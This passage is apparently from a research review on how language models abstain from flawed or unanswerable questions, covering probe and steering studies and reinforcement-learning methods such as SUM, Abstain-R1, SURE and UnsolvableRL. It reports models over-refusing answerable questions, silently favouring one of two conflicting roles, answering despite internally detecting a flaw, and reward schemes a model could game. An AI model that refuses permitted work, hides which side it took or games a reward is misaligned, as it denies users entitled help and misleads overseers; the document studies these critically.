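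Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, found a similar gap with conflicting roles. They gave five small and medium-sized models two opposed roles at once, such as buyer and seller or risk-seeking and risk-averse, and didn't say which took priority. When asked directly whether one response could satisfy both roles, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of cases. When they carried out tasks in those roles, they stated the conflict in 22% of responses, hinted at tension in another 36% and didn't mention it in the remaining 42%.

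Users would often have seen no sign that the model had taken a side. In 45% of responses, the model followed one role and ignored the other. Among the responses that looked like compromises, 35% leaned towards one role. When the roles were buyer and seller, 48% of responses favoured the buyer outright and 14% favoured the seller.

The 72% and the 22% are not quite comparable. Every pair of roles in the study was opposed, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate for the direct check, and a model inclined to agree that there is a conflict would score well even if it could not detect one. Some tasks may also have allowed a response in which the roles hardly clashed. *ConInstruct* included instructions without conflicts, so its detection scores are more convincing.

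Both studies ask the model about a conflict, which directs it to look for one. A correct reply therefore doesn't show that the model had detected the conflict while doing the task. To find out whether it had, researchers have to examine the model's internal state.

### Probes and internal signs of a flaw

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Qwen3-4B, for example, has 36 layers and uses 2,560 numbers per token. A probe is a small separate classifier that tries to predict some property of the text from these numbers. To build one for unanswerable questions, researchers run the model on questions whose status they know, record the activations $x$ and fit a list of weights $\theta$ so that

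$$p(\text{unanswerable}) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

is high for unanswerable questions and low for answerable ones. The dot product multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and $\sigma$ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers then try the probe on new questions.

If a classifier can use a model's activations to tell answerable from unanswerable questions, the activations contain information that separates the two groups. That information may not be about the flaw itself, since the unanswerable questions might just be shorter. The model might also not use this information when it answers.

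Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, applied probes to five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They first gave the models 1,000 problems from SUM, with a prompt that explicitly allowed "I don't know". When the models failed, they either invented the missing information and answered, or repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

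Liu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half the cases where a model had kept repeating its reasoning, it correctly abstained at one of these interruptions. The models could usually explain the flaw too, but the researchers had asked why the question was unanswerable, which revealed that it was flawed.

They trained the probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems and used another 200 pairs to choose the best layer. Probe accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and in most cases exceeded 80% by the end. By then, however, a model may have written that information is missing, and the probe could be picking up that remark. The result therefore shows that the model's internal states reflect the flaw at some point during the reasoning, but not that the model recognised it on first reading.

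An 80% accurate probe would also make a poor automatic filter where flawed questions are rare. If 100 of 1,000 questions were flawed, it would catch about 80 of them and wrongly flag about 180 of the other 900.

Liu and colleagues got better results than this suggests. They monitored each model's activations during reasoning and steered the model towards abstaining when they detected a flaw. Abstention on unanswerable SUM problems rose from 16.9% to 60.9% for the weakest model and from 54.2% to 78.2% for the strongest. Accuracy on the answerable SUM problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points and rose slightly for one model. Perhaps the models would have failed some of the wrongly flagged problems anyway. The method did not change the models' weights, so most of the additional abstentions drew on abilities the models already had.

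Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, measured activations before the model had written anything, so the probe could not rely on the model's own remarks. They made matched pairs of mathematics and code questions in which one version breaks a formal rule. For instance, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but a model may answer 0.

Du and Hu subtracted the average activations for answerable questions from the average for impossible ones, instead of fitting a weight for each activation. They first removed the main ways in which answerable questions differ from each other, such as topic and format. The result is a single direction in activation space, and a question's score is how closely its activations align with it. Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the average AUROC for telling impossible questions from answerable ones was 0.939.

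They also tested whether the direction affects behaviour by steering the models, which means adding the direction to the activations or subtracting it while the model writes. Adding it made some models treat answerable questions as invalid, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. In the strongest results, steering changed the type of response 33 to 52 percentage points more often than a random direction did. This is better evidence than a probe alone because it shows that changing the signal changes the reply. The exact figures are less certain because a language model helped label the replies and the first author did not check every one.

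A model's internal activity can also indicate a false premise while its output still favours an answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) describes giving Ministral 3B a passage about a Scottish election. The passage mentions that many key Labour figures were not returned to parliament, and the question asks which party had many key figures returned. Some of the model's components gave a strong signal to abstain, but its overall output slightly favoured answering. This is only one example, but it suggests that a weak preference for answering can override an abstention signal the model has already computed.

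### Whether ambiguity and missing knowledge share a representation

Query injection would be more likely to improve calibration if a model represented a flawed question much as it represents a gap in its knowledge. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared ambiguity, missing knowledge and harmful requests as reasons for abstaining, mainly in Qwen3-4B. They built pairs of questions that differ as little as possible. "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" is clear, but without "2006" it could refer to more than one film. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real novel with an invented one.

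They computed a direction from 64 pairs of each type, much as Du and Hu had done. When asked a vague question about when "the bill" on the US Pledge of Allegiance was introduced, the model confidently answered 1940, but adding the ambiguity direction made it ask which bill the user meant. This steering also made the model abstain more on clear questions, so it could cause over-refusal as well as useful caution.

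The researchers compared the directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was 0.163 for ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.190 for missing knowledge and harmful requests, and 0.092 for ambiguity and harmful requests. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so an overlap of 0.163 is unlikely to be due to chance. The overlap is still small, since less than 3% of the squared length of one direction lies along the other.

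Ambiguity and missing knowledge therefore share a small part of their representation in Qwen3-4B, and the overlap affects behaviour. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model abstain less on questions about invented things, but had almost no effect on its refusals of harmful requests. Steering with either the missing-knowledge or the harmfulness direction changed abstention for all three reasons: ambiguity, missing knowledge and harmfulness.

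Du and Hu found a cosine of 0.087 between their direction for impossible questions and the one for refusing harmful requests, and call the two nearly orthogonal. But Itai and colleagues treat similar values as evidence of a shared component. Both descriptions fit a weak but real connection, so training a model to refuse harmful requests probably does little to improve how it handles impossible questions.

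*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) gives another reason to expect limited carry-over. It sorts questions into those a model answers correctly, those it answers wrongly and those with no answer. Abstention methods usually rely on the uncertainty of the generated answer, but separating answerable from unanswerable questions required a different signal. This held in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, including on real users' questions with false premises. It matches Wen and colleagues' distinction between answerability and confidence.

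The result for ambiguity comes mostly from one small model, with Llama-3.2-3B as a second check. Itai and colleagues also computed and tested the directions using the same kind of question pairs, so the overlap might differ for ambiguous questions from real users.

### What this means for training

If a model already detects a flaw, training only has to connect that signal to a suitable reply, and a few examples may be enough. Prompting results, like those from steering, provide some evidence for this. Kirichenko and colleagues raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, without much loss of precision, by adding instructions that described when to abstain. A few sentences could hardly have taught the models to detect flaws, so they could probably detect them already.

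A developer could check this by running probes before and after training. If abstention rises sharply after a few hundred examples but a probe separates flawed questions from sound ones no better than before, the training has probably taught the model to express information it already encoded. If the probe also improves a lot, the model has learned to recognise flaws better, and the developer should expect to need more varied examples.

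The case for using few examples is strongest for impossible calculations and weakest for ambiguity. Itai and colleagues found that activations for questions about real things separated clearly from those for questions about invented things in the middle layers, but activations for clear and ambiguous questions did not. A model may have to learn to recognise many ambiguities before it can mention them. That would fit the earlier finding that models mostly settle on one reading of an ambiguous question.

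Even a few examples might also teach a model to mistakenly link "I don't know" to unusual wording or to difficult questions in general. Near-identical pairs of questions would help prevent this. For example, a developer could include the garden question with two conflicting lengths and the same question with only one, and reward abstention only on the contradictory version.

Even if a probe detects flawed questions well, that does not show that the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Ambiguity and missing knowledge overlap slightly, so ambiguity could still have some effect on confidence, and other researchers have used ambiguity directions to improve confidence scores.

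## Reinforcement learning with unanswerable mathematics problems

The most direct test of query injection adds deliberately unanswerable mathematics problems to reinforcement learning, the training stage that lowered abstention in the Tulu 3 models. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that ordinary training with verifiable rewards made models less likely to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, a drop they call the "hallucination tax". When they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, three of their four models refused such questions most of the time, and accuracy usually fell only slightly. It is less clear whether the models learned to judge their own answers, and later studies that also scored answerable questions found many unnecessary refusals.

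### Spoiling the problems

Song and colleagues started with DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 mathematics problems, many from competitions. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite problems so that they had no answer, and named the resulting dataset Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). The prompt described five kinds of edit and gave an example of each.

| Edit | Original | Spoiled version |
|---|---|---|
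| Delete key information | Suzanne runs a 5-kilometre race, and her parents' donation doubles with each kilometre | Suzanne runs a race of unstated length |
| Make key information ambiguous | Nadine has 20 white pebbles and half as many red ones | Nadine has more than 20 white pebbles |
| Add an unrealistic condition | A machine makes 30 cans every 30 minutes | The machine makes 30 cans every 0 minutes |
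| Ask about an unrelated object | How many marbles does Alex have? | How many marbles does Johnson, who isn't in the problem, have? |
| Delete the question | How old is Jennifer's sister now? | How? |

The prompt instructed o3-mini to try solving each rewritten problem and to edit the problem again if it still had an answer. It also banned giveaway words such as "unknown" and "missing", and allowed o3-mini to decline when no reasonable edit was possible.

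In a harder example, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the erased number must be 7. The edit removes the fact that the numbers start with 1, and four answers then fit:

| Numbers on the board | Erased number |
|---|---|
| 1 to 69 | 7 |
| 10 to 61 | 40 |
| 18 to 52 | 21 |
| 27 to 44 | 37 |

In the paper's illustration, a model with ordinary training assumes there were 18 numbers and answers 37. A model trained with SUM correctly replies "I don't know", but it reasons that infinitely many combinations are possible, when there are only four.

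Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 300 edits. They judged 86.93% of o3-mini's edits correct, compared with 66.78% for GPT-4o, which often left a problem solvable or broke it too obviously. The two researchers' judgments had a Cohen's kappa of 0.519, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so even people with relevant expertise found some edits hard to classify. If about 13% of o3-mini's edits failed, up to 1.3% of all training problems would be mislabeled in a 10% mixture, and up to 6.5% in a 50% mixture. A model that solved one of these problems would get no reward.

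SUM provides little evidence about contradictions in particular, since they make up only part of the "unrealistic condition" type. One example gives a polynomial's values at 1, 4 and so on in steps of three, but ends the list at $3n-1$, which those steps never reach. A reader could easily take this for a misprint. The garden with two different lengths is a clearer contradiction than most of the published SUM examples.

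### When refusing earns more than answering

Song and colleagues added an instruction to every question, telling the model to put "I don't know." in a box if it didn't know the answer. Mathematics training usually uses a box for final answers, which lets a program find and check them. The program gave 1 point for a correct answer to an answerable problem, 1 point for a boxed "I don't know." on an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else, including a reply that explained the problem's flaw but left out the exact phrase.

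This is the simple reward scheme analysed earlier, in which the average reward is $u$ for refusing and $(1-u)q$ for answering. The paper does not calculate when refusing earns more, but it can do so even when the problem is probably answerable. For example, a model might estimate a 0.3 chance that a problem is flawed ($u$) and a 0.2 chance of solving it if it is sound ($q$). Refusing then earns 0.3 on average and answering earns 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the model should refuse. If $q$ were 0.8, answering would earn 0.56 and the model should answer.

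The best choice therefore depends partly on the model's ability, so this reward could teach it something about its accuracy, but only on problems that look as if they might be flawed.

The share of unanswerable problems in the training data also affects when a model should refuse. A model that could not recognise flawed problems at all would have to use that share as $u$. It should then refuse when $q$ is below about 11% if 10% of the problems are unanswerable, 43% if 30% are, and 100% if half are. Real models can usually detect some flaws, so they should refuse less than this, but more unanswerable data should still make them refuse more answerable problems.

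### Refusals and accuracy after training

Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They kept 300 DeepScaleR problems for testing and used the other 40,007 for training, replacing 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of them with unanswerable versions. Each run lasted 200 steps.

When the training mixture contained no unanswerable problems, all four models refused less often after training. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP, a set of flawed word problems labelled by people, fell from 0.30 to 0.08. The size of this effect varies a good deal between models. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured abstention on AbstentionBench before and after ordinary reinforcement learning in mathematics. The F1 score for abstention fell by only 1.2 to 2.6 points in three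 Qwen3 models, but by 14.9 points in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

The next table compares Song and colleagues' models after ordinary training (left of each arrow) and after training with 10% SUM (right). The first three rows give refusal rates on unanswerable questions, and the rest give accuracy on answerable ones.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
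|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUM, refusals | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| UMWP, refusals | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.00 → 0.04 |
| SelfAware, refusals | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.16 → 0.35 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| MATH-500, accuracy | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.43 → 0.40 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
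| AMC23, accuracy | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.15 → 0.12 | 0.57 → 0.47 |

The gains on UMWP are good evidence that the three larger models learned more than o3-mini's editing habits, because people wrote or checked those questions and none appeared in training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell by 5 percentage points, or about 66 of 1,320 questions. Song and colleagues report only accuracy for the answerable sets, so the model may have refused those questions or answered them incorrectly.

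Refusals may not explain every loss. The 1.5B model lost 10 points on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, although it hardly learned to refuse. Those 10 points are only about four problems, so some of the change may be chance.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces, which may explain why the 1.5B model failed to learn to refuse with 10% SUM. After ordinary training, this model never refused a flawed mathematics problem in the tests, so it may have produced too few refusals for the program to reward. With 30% SUM, its average refusal rate over the three unanswerable sets rose to about 0.9. The two instruction-trained models often learned to refuse within 50 steps, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150.

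As the share of SUM increased, refusals of unanswerable questions levelled off and accuracy on answerable problems usually fell. Qwen2.5-7B refused less than 20% of unanswerable questions with 1% SUM, about 80% with 10%, and about 95% with 30% or 50%. Its average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 0.55 with no SUM to 0.45 with 50%. Accuracy also fell from 0.36 to 0.25 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from around 0.49 to 0.43 for the 1.5B model, but stayed between 0.50 and 0.53 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

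A model that could not recognise flawed problems would do best in a 50% mixture by refusing almost everything, and its accuracy would fall towards zero. Even the models with the larger losses kept most of their accuracy, so they must have learned to separate most of the flawed problems from the sound ones.

### Did the models learn their own limits?

Song and colleagues conclude that their models use reasoning to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. Their main evidence comes from SelfAware, a set of questions outside mathematics, such as where all aliens are located. After training only on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of these questions.

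However, this test used only SelfAware's 1,032 unanswerable questions. Song and colleagues did not score the set's 2,337 answerable questions, which were chosen to resemble the unanswerable ones, so a model that refused every question outside mathematics would get a perfect score. The result shows that refusal spread to a new subject, but not that the model could still tell which questions in that subject had answers. The study also reports no measure of calibration, such as ECE or AUROC.

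Li and colleagues scored answerable questions in a separate test of the SUM data. They fine-tuned models on about 23,000 unanswerable problems and 57,000 ordinary ones, all with written reasoning from a larger model, and then trained them with ordinary reinforcement learning in mathematics. They compared these models with ones trained by their own method, which first teaches a model to judge which of two solutions has the more trustworthy reasoning. The SUM models had higher F1 scores for abstention, but also declined many answerable questions. At 14 billion parameters, the SUM model answered 76.7% of the answerable questions correctly, and the other model answered 85.2%. When the prompt invited abstention, these figures fell to 68.1% and 84.0%.

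The gap cannot be attributed to SUM alone, because the comparison model had its own special training. Li and colleagues also taught refusal by example, so their result may not apply to training with Song and colleagues' reward. Their result does show that a model can score well on unanswerable questions while losing substantial performance elsewhere.

Another weakness is that Song and colleagues' models may depend on the instruction added to every prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) included a similar instruction in half of their training prompts and removed it from all the test prompts. Accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They therefore advise developers to keep the instruction in the system prompt, the text a model receives before a user's message. Such dependence isn't inevitable,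 since Li and colleagues' SUM models still had the higher abstention scores when the prompt didn't mention abstaining.

Wang and colleagues also provide some evidence that training a model to refuse unanswerable problems need not make it refuse indiscriminately. Their training combined SUM problems with general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and gave a small reward for refusing. In one version, Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on unanswerable SUM problems rose from 5.5% to 74.2%. Its accuracy on TriviaQA also rose, from 33.7% to 45.4%, and its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%. It declined about a quarter of the TriviaQA questions, compared with almost none before. However, the training included other TriviaQA questions, which gave the model direct practice in deciding when to answer them, so the result does not show that mathematics problems alone would have the same effect.

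### Rewarding an explanation

Song and colleagues reward "I don't know" regardless of the reason given, so the model would not be penalized for the mistaken claim about infinitely many combinations on the blackboard. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, reserve most of the reward for identifying what is wrong. In one of their examples, a positive number $x$ satisfies $\cos(\arctan x) = x$, and the model is asked for $x^2 + y$. It can work out $x^2$, but nothing in the problem determines $y$, so a useful refusal has to ask for $y$.

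For an unanswerable problem, the model earns 0.3 for a boxed "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it then explains the flaw correctly. A small language model checks the explanation against a reference. For an answerable problem, the model earns 1 for a correct answer and loses 1 for refusing, a penalty that Song and colleagues' rule lacks. Every response can also earn a point for following the required format.

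The checker was strict. In a sample of 174 explanations of SUM problems, it rejected 94 that o4-mini, a stronger model, accepted, and accepted only 2 that o4-mini rejected. Its strictness made it hard to earn the reward with a vague explanation, but also left many good explanations with only 0.3.

Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples, which paired questions from several AbstentionBench datasets with reasoning and replies written by DeepSeek-V3. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on SUM, with about 30% of the problems unanswerable. The study covers missing information, false premises, contradictions and unknown answers, but excludes ambiguous questions.

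They tested the model on Abstain-Test, a set of about 2,900 questions, and trained other versions to find out what each part of the method contributed. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Version | Correct on answerable questions | Refused answerable questions | Refused unanswerable questions | Refused and explained the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
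| Starting model with five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| Training without unanswerable problems | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

The starting model refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, so its refusals were a misleading sign of a flawed question. Abstain-R1 refused unanswerable questions more than three times as often as answerable ones. It also refused more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, which refused 52.2% of them.

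Reinforcement learning alone taught the model to refuse, but without supervised examples it rarely explained the flaw correctly. Including five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, also had a large effect. This supports the earlier suggestion that models can already detect many flaws and mainly need to learn how to respond to them.

Abstain-R1's accuracy on answerable questions rose by 8.4 points, but the unanswerable problems did not cause that gain, because the version trained without them answered 67.5% correctly, 10.3 points more than Abstain-R1. Abstain-R1 refused 20.4% of answerable questions. If the two versions are otherwise equally able, it would have answered about half of these correctly, so about half of these refusals would be over-refusals. That rate compares with 71.9% on the answerable questions it did answer, so its refusals seem to fall on harder questions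 more often than random refusals would. This is only indirect evidence of better self-knowledge, because the two versions may differ in ability as well as caution.

The effect also varied by subject. In mathematics, refusals of answerable questions fell from 4.5% to 0.4% and accuracy rose from 46.6% to 71.2%. On questions of world knowledge, those refusals rose from 21.5% to 39.0% and accuracy fell from 42.5% to 37.0%, while refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 20.5% to 58.5%. The model became somewhat better at telling the two kinds of world-knowledge question apart, but it also refused many more of the answerable ones. A test restricted to unanswerable questions would have shown only the improvement. Liang and colleagues, following Song and colleagues, use only the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, and report that refusals rose from 82.3% to 91.4%.

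Most of Abstain-Test comes from the same datasets as the supervised examples, which probably helped the model's results on it. On Abstain-QA, which the researchers did not use in training, refusals of unanswerable questions rose less, by 10.1 points to 40.1%, and refusals of answerable ones rose by 1.5 points to 16.8%. The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "calibrated abstention", but the paper measures the balance between these refusal rates and does not compare the model's confidence with its accuracy.

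### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Reasoning models often notice a missing fact early and then keep working on the problem anyway. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models needed at most about 25% of their reasoning on unanswerable questions to first mention that information was missing. They designed a reward, called SURE, that penalises whatever comes after that point:

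$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,\mathrm{acc} - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here acc is 1 for a correct answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Another language model finds that sentence. If it finds none in the first 1,000 tokens, there is no penalty.

A model that notices the missing fact in sentence 10, writes 30 more sentences and then abstains correctly gets a reward of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it stops after sentence 12, it gets about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the missing fact later, but Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the models generally shortened their reasoning instead.

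The SURE experiments trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, including grade-school problems with one necessary quantity removed, and every prompt included a warning that information might be missing. In the main results, SURE raised the abstention rate on unanswerable questions by an average of 17.5 percentage points (the abstract gives 14.7%). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter.

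Most of the improvement in abstention probably came from the unanswerable questions and the reward for handling them correctly, because training with that reward alone also raised abstention. The next table gives the smaller models' results on AbstentionBench, excluding questions that are subjective or have false premises. The token counts are averages over all four models and both test sets.

| Reward | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions | Tokens of reasoning on unanswerable questions |
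|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.69 | 0.72 | 1,261 |
| Correctness only | 0.85 | 0.69 | 1,170 |
| Correctness with a penalty on all long reasoning | 0.84 | 0.64 | 243 |
| SURE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 591 |

SURE produced less abstention here than the simpler rewards but preserved accuracy better. On the spoiled grade-school problems, it produced more abstention than the correctness-only reward in one of the four models, about the same in another and less in the other two. Its clearer advantage is saving computation without the accuracy loss that came with penalising all long reasoning.

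Under the correctness-only reward, accuracy over both test sets fell by only 2 points, even though so many of the training questions were unanswerable. A model that could not recognise unanswerable questions would have done best by always abstaining, so the models could evidently tell most of them from the answerable ones. Removing a quantity from a grade-school problem may leave a more obvious gap than many of the edits to competition problems in SUM.

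Some over-refusal probably remained, since Qwen3-4B trained with SURE abstained on 18.4% of answerable questions in a separate test. The probe-based method of Liu and colleagues, which stops the reasoning when a model's activations suggest a flaw, abstained on 33.3% of these questions. Overall, it was no better than the untrained model at deciding when to abstain.

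## Reinforcement learning with contradictions built into problems

Few SUM problems contain a clear contradiction, so training on them is a weak test of whether models can learn to spot one. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* by training models on a mix of solvable problems and impossible ones, which had contradictory conditions or no solution. After training, Qwen3-4B recognised 87.5% of impossible problems, up from 38.8%. However, most of the test problems were puzzles of the same types as in training, and the model did much worse on competition mathematics.

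### Building a contradiction backwards

Peng and colleagues call their dataset UnsolvableQA. Its mathematics problems come from the AIME, an American competition for secondary-school students. The researchers made the impossible versions by a method they call reverse construction, which starts from the solution instead of the question.

First, the model DeepSeek-Reasoner has to solve the original problem correctly and write out its reasoning. It then plans where in the solution to put a contradiction and how the contradiction will work. The plan can add an outside condition that conflicts with the solution, or change a step so that it breaks a basic rule of mathematics. Finally, a model writes a new problem statement that matches the contradictory solution and keeps the style and difficulty of the original.

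For example, a problem might ask for the area of a rectangular garden with a perimeter of 40 metres and a length of 12 metres. The solution finds a width of 8 metres and an area of 96 square metres. Those measurements also fix the diagonal at about 14.4 metres, so the plan could be to contradict that value. The new problem adds that a straight path between opposite corners is 15 metres long. No rectangle meets all three conditions, but a model that ignores the path will still answer 96.

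In the earlier garden question with two lengths, the contradiction was visible in the text. Here it appears only after some calculation, and in a real example from the paper it is even harder to find. The problem defines $N$ as the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1, which is 5,694. It asks for the sum of the quotient and remainder when $N$ is divided by 1,000, which is 5 + 694 = 699. It also states that $N$ and this sum leave the same remainder when divided by 7, but the remainders are 3 and 6. DeepSeek-V3.2 detected the contradiction only after finding $N$ and checking the extra condition.

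The labels on these problems are less certain than the method suggests. DeepSeek-R1 first looks for a contradiction in the new problem. If it finds none, it checks again after seeing the planned contradiction, and the problem stays in the dataset if the model now agrees that it is impossible. The second check keeps contradictions that are hard to find, but it also hints at the desired answer. Peng and colleagues report no human check, and people who checked the SUM edits rejected about 13% of them. Gemini 3 Pro solved 95% of the ordinary AIME test problems but flagged only 21.2% of the impossible ones, which may be because the contradictions are very well hidden or because some are not contradictions.

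### Puzzles that a program can prove impossible

This doubt doesn't apply to most of the dataset, because a program can check every possible solution. In Game24, the player uses arithmetic to combine a few whole numbers into 24. The numbers 4, 4, 6 and 12 work, since (12 − 4 − 4) × 6 = 24, but four 1s do not. The program tries every expression, using exact fractions so that it doesn't miss a solution because of rounding.

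The other puzzles need more specialised checks:

- A Hamiltonian path visits every point in a network exactly once, and a Hamiltonian cycle also returns to its start. The researchers make networks impossible by adding dead ends or cutting them into separate parts, and a logic solver confirms that no route exists.
- In Hitori, the player shades cells in a number grid so that no unshaded number repeats in a row or column. Shaded cells can't touch along an edge, and the unshaded cells must stay connected. In one impossible grid, three 2s stacked in the last column force shading that cuts off the corner cell above them.
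- For mazes, the program blocks a point on the route and then searches every cell that the player can still reach. If the exit is among them, it discards the maze or adds more obstacles.

The training set has 637 problems (348 solvable, 289 impossible), and the test set has 899 (458 solvable, 441 impossible). Only 32 of the impossible training problems and 47 of the impossible test problems come from reverse construction. The study therefore mainly tests models on impossible puzzles, with relatively few contradictions written into ordinary questions.

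### Rewards for two kinds of refusal

The training method, UnsolvableRL, gives the model two ways to decline. It can put "unsolvable" in the answer box if the problem has no solution, or "beyond my capabilities" if it predicts that its answer would be wrong. These match the earlier distinction between whether a question can be answered and how confident the model is. The table shows the reward for each reply.

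| Reply | Solvable problem | Impossible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong or made-up answer | 0 | 0 |
| "Unsolvable" | −0.5 | 1 |
| "Beyond my capabilities" | $\lambda(\tau-\beta)$ | $\lambda(\tau-\beta)$ |

The training uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares a model's responses to the same problem with each other. The model writes 12 responses to each problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

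Suppose a solvable problem gets three correct answers, seven wrong answers and two replies of "unsolvable". With no penalty, the average reward is 0.25, and the wrong answers and "unsolvable" replies both score −0.58 after the adjustment. With the penalty of 0.5, the wrong answers score −0.32 and the "unsolvable" replies −1.30. The penalty therefore discourages the model more strongly from wrongly calling a problem unsolvable than from giving a wrong answer.

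It also changes the calculation from the SUM experiments, where a model that saw a 0.3 chance of a flaw and a 0.2 chance of solving a sound problem did better to refuse. Replying "unsolvable" now earns an average of 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.7 = −0.05, while answering still earns 0.14. In general, "unsolvable" is the better reply when

$$\frac{u}{1-u} > q + 0.5$$

where $u$ is the model's estimate that the problem is flawed and $q$ its chance of solving the problem if it is sound. Without the penalty, a model with almost no chance of solving a problem should call it unsolvable on the slightest suspicion. With the penalty, even that model needs $u$ to be above one third. A very able model needs it to be above 0.6, so the decision depends less on ability than before.

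The reward for "beyond my capabilities" is meant for problems that are sound but too hard. In the formula, $\tau$ is a target accuracy, $\beta$ is the share of the 12 responses that are correct, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. The paper does not give a value for $\lambda$, so the figures here assume it is 1. The target starts at 0.4. If 3 of the 12 responses are correct, a refusal earns 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, and if 9 are correct, it loses 0.35. The target then rises steadily to 0.88 at step 320, when training of the final Qwen models ends. At that point, the same two refusals would earn 0.63 and 0.13.

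A model that seldom refuses earns about $\beta$ by answering, so refusing earns more when $\tau - \beta > \beta$, or when $\beta$ is below half the target $\tau$. That cut-off rises from 0.2 to 0.44 during training. The formula has a weakness because a refusal counts as incorrect when the program calculates $\beta$. If the model refuses almost every time, $\beta$ falls to nearly zero and refusing earns about 0.88 late in training, even on a problem the model could solve 80% of the time. The final models refused fairly rarely, so this does not seem to have happened to them.

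### Results by type of problem

The next table shows results for Qwen3-4B before and after 320 training steps. All figures are percentages, and the averages give each row equal weight. The last column covers solvable and impossible problems together.

| Test | Solvable problems answered correctly | Impossible problems recognised | "Beyond my capabilities" after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game24 | 81.0 → 94.5 | 17.0 → 99.0 | 0.0 |
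| Hamiltonian cycle | 37.5 → 41.1 | 57.0 → 94.5 | 26.8 |
| Hamiltonian path | 37.0 → 55.0 | 56.5 → 96.5 | 19.0 |
| Hitori | 34.5 → 63.5 | 6.5 → 94.5 | 2.3 |
| Easy mazes | 32.7 → 96.5 | 55.6 → 98.9 | 0.0 |
| Hard mazes | 13.3 → 65.8 | 64.5 → 89.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME mathematics | 67.9 → 69.6 | 14.8 → 40.4 | 0.0 |
| Average | 43.4 → 69.4 | 38.8 → 87.5 | 6.9 |

The model recognised at least 89% of the impossible puzzles of every type and also solved more of the solvable ones, so it cannot simply have learned to reject everything. On the mathematics problems it recognised only 40.4%, or about 19 of 47. The paper's main results table lists 62.2% for these problems, which raises the average to 90.7%. Peng and colleagues do not explain the difference, and their comparisons between training methods use the lower figures.

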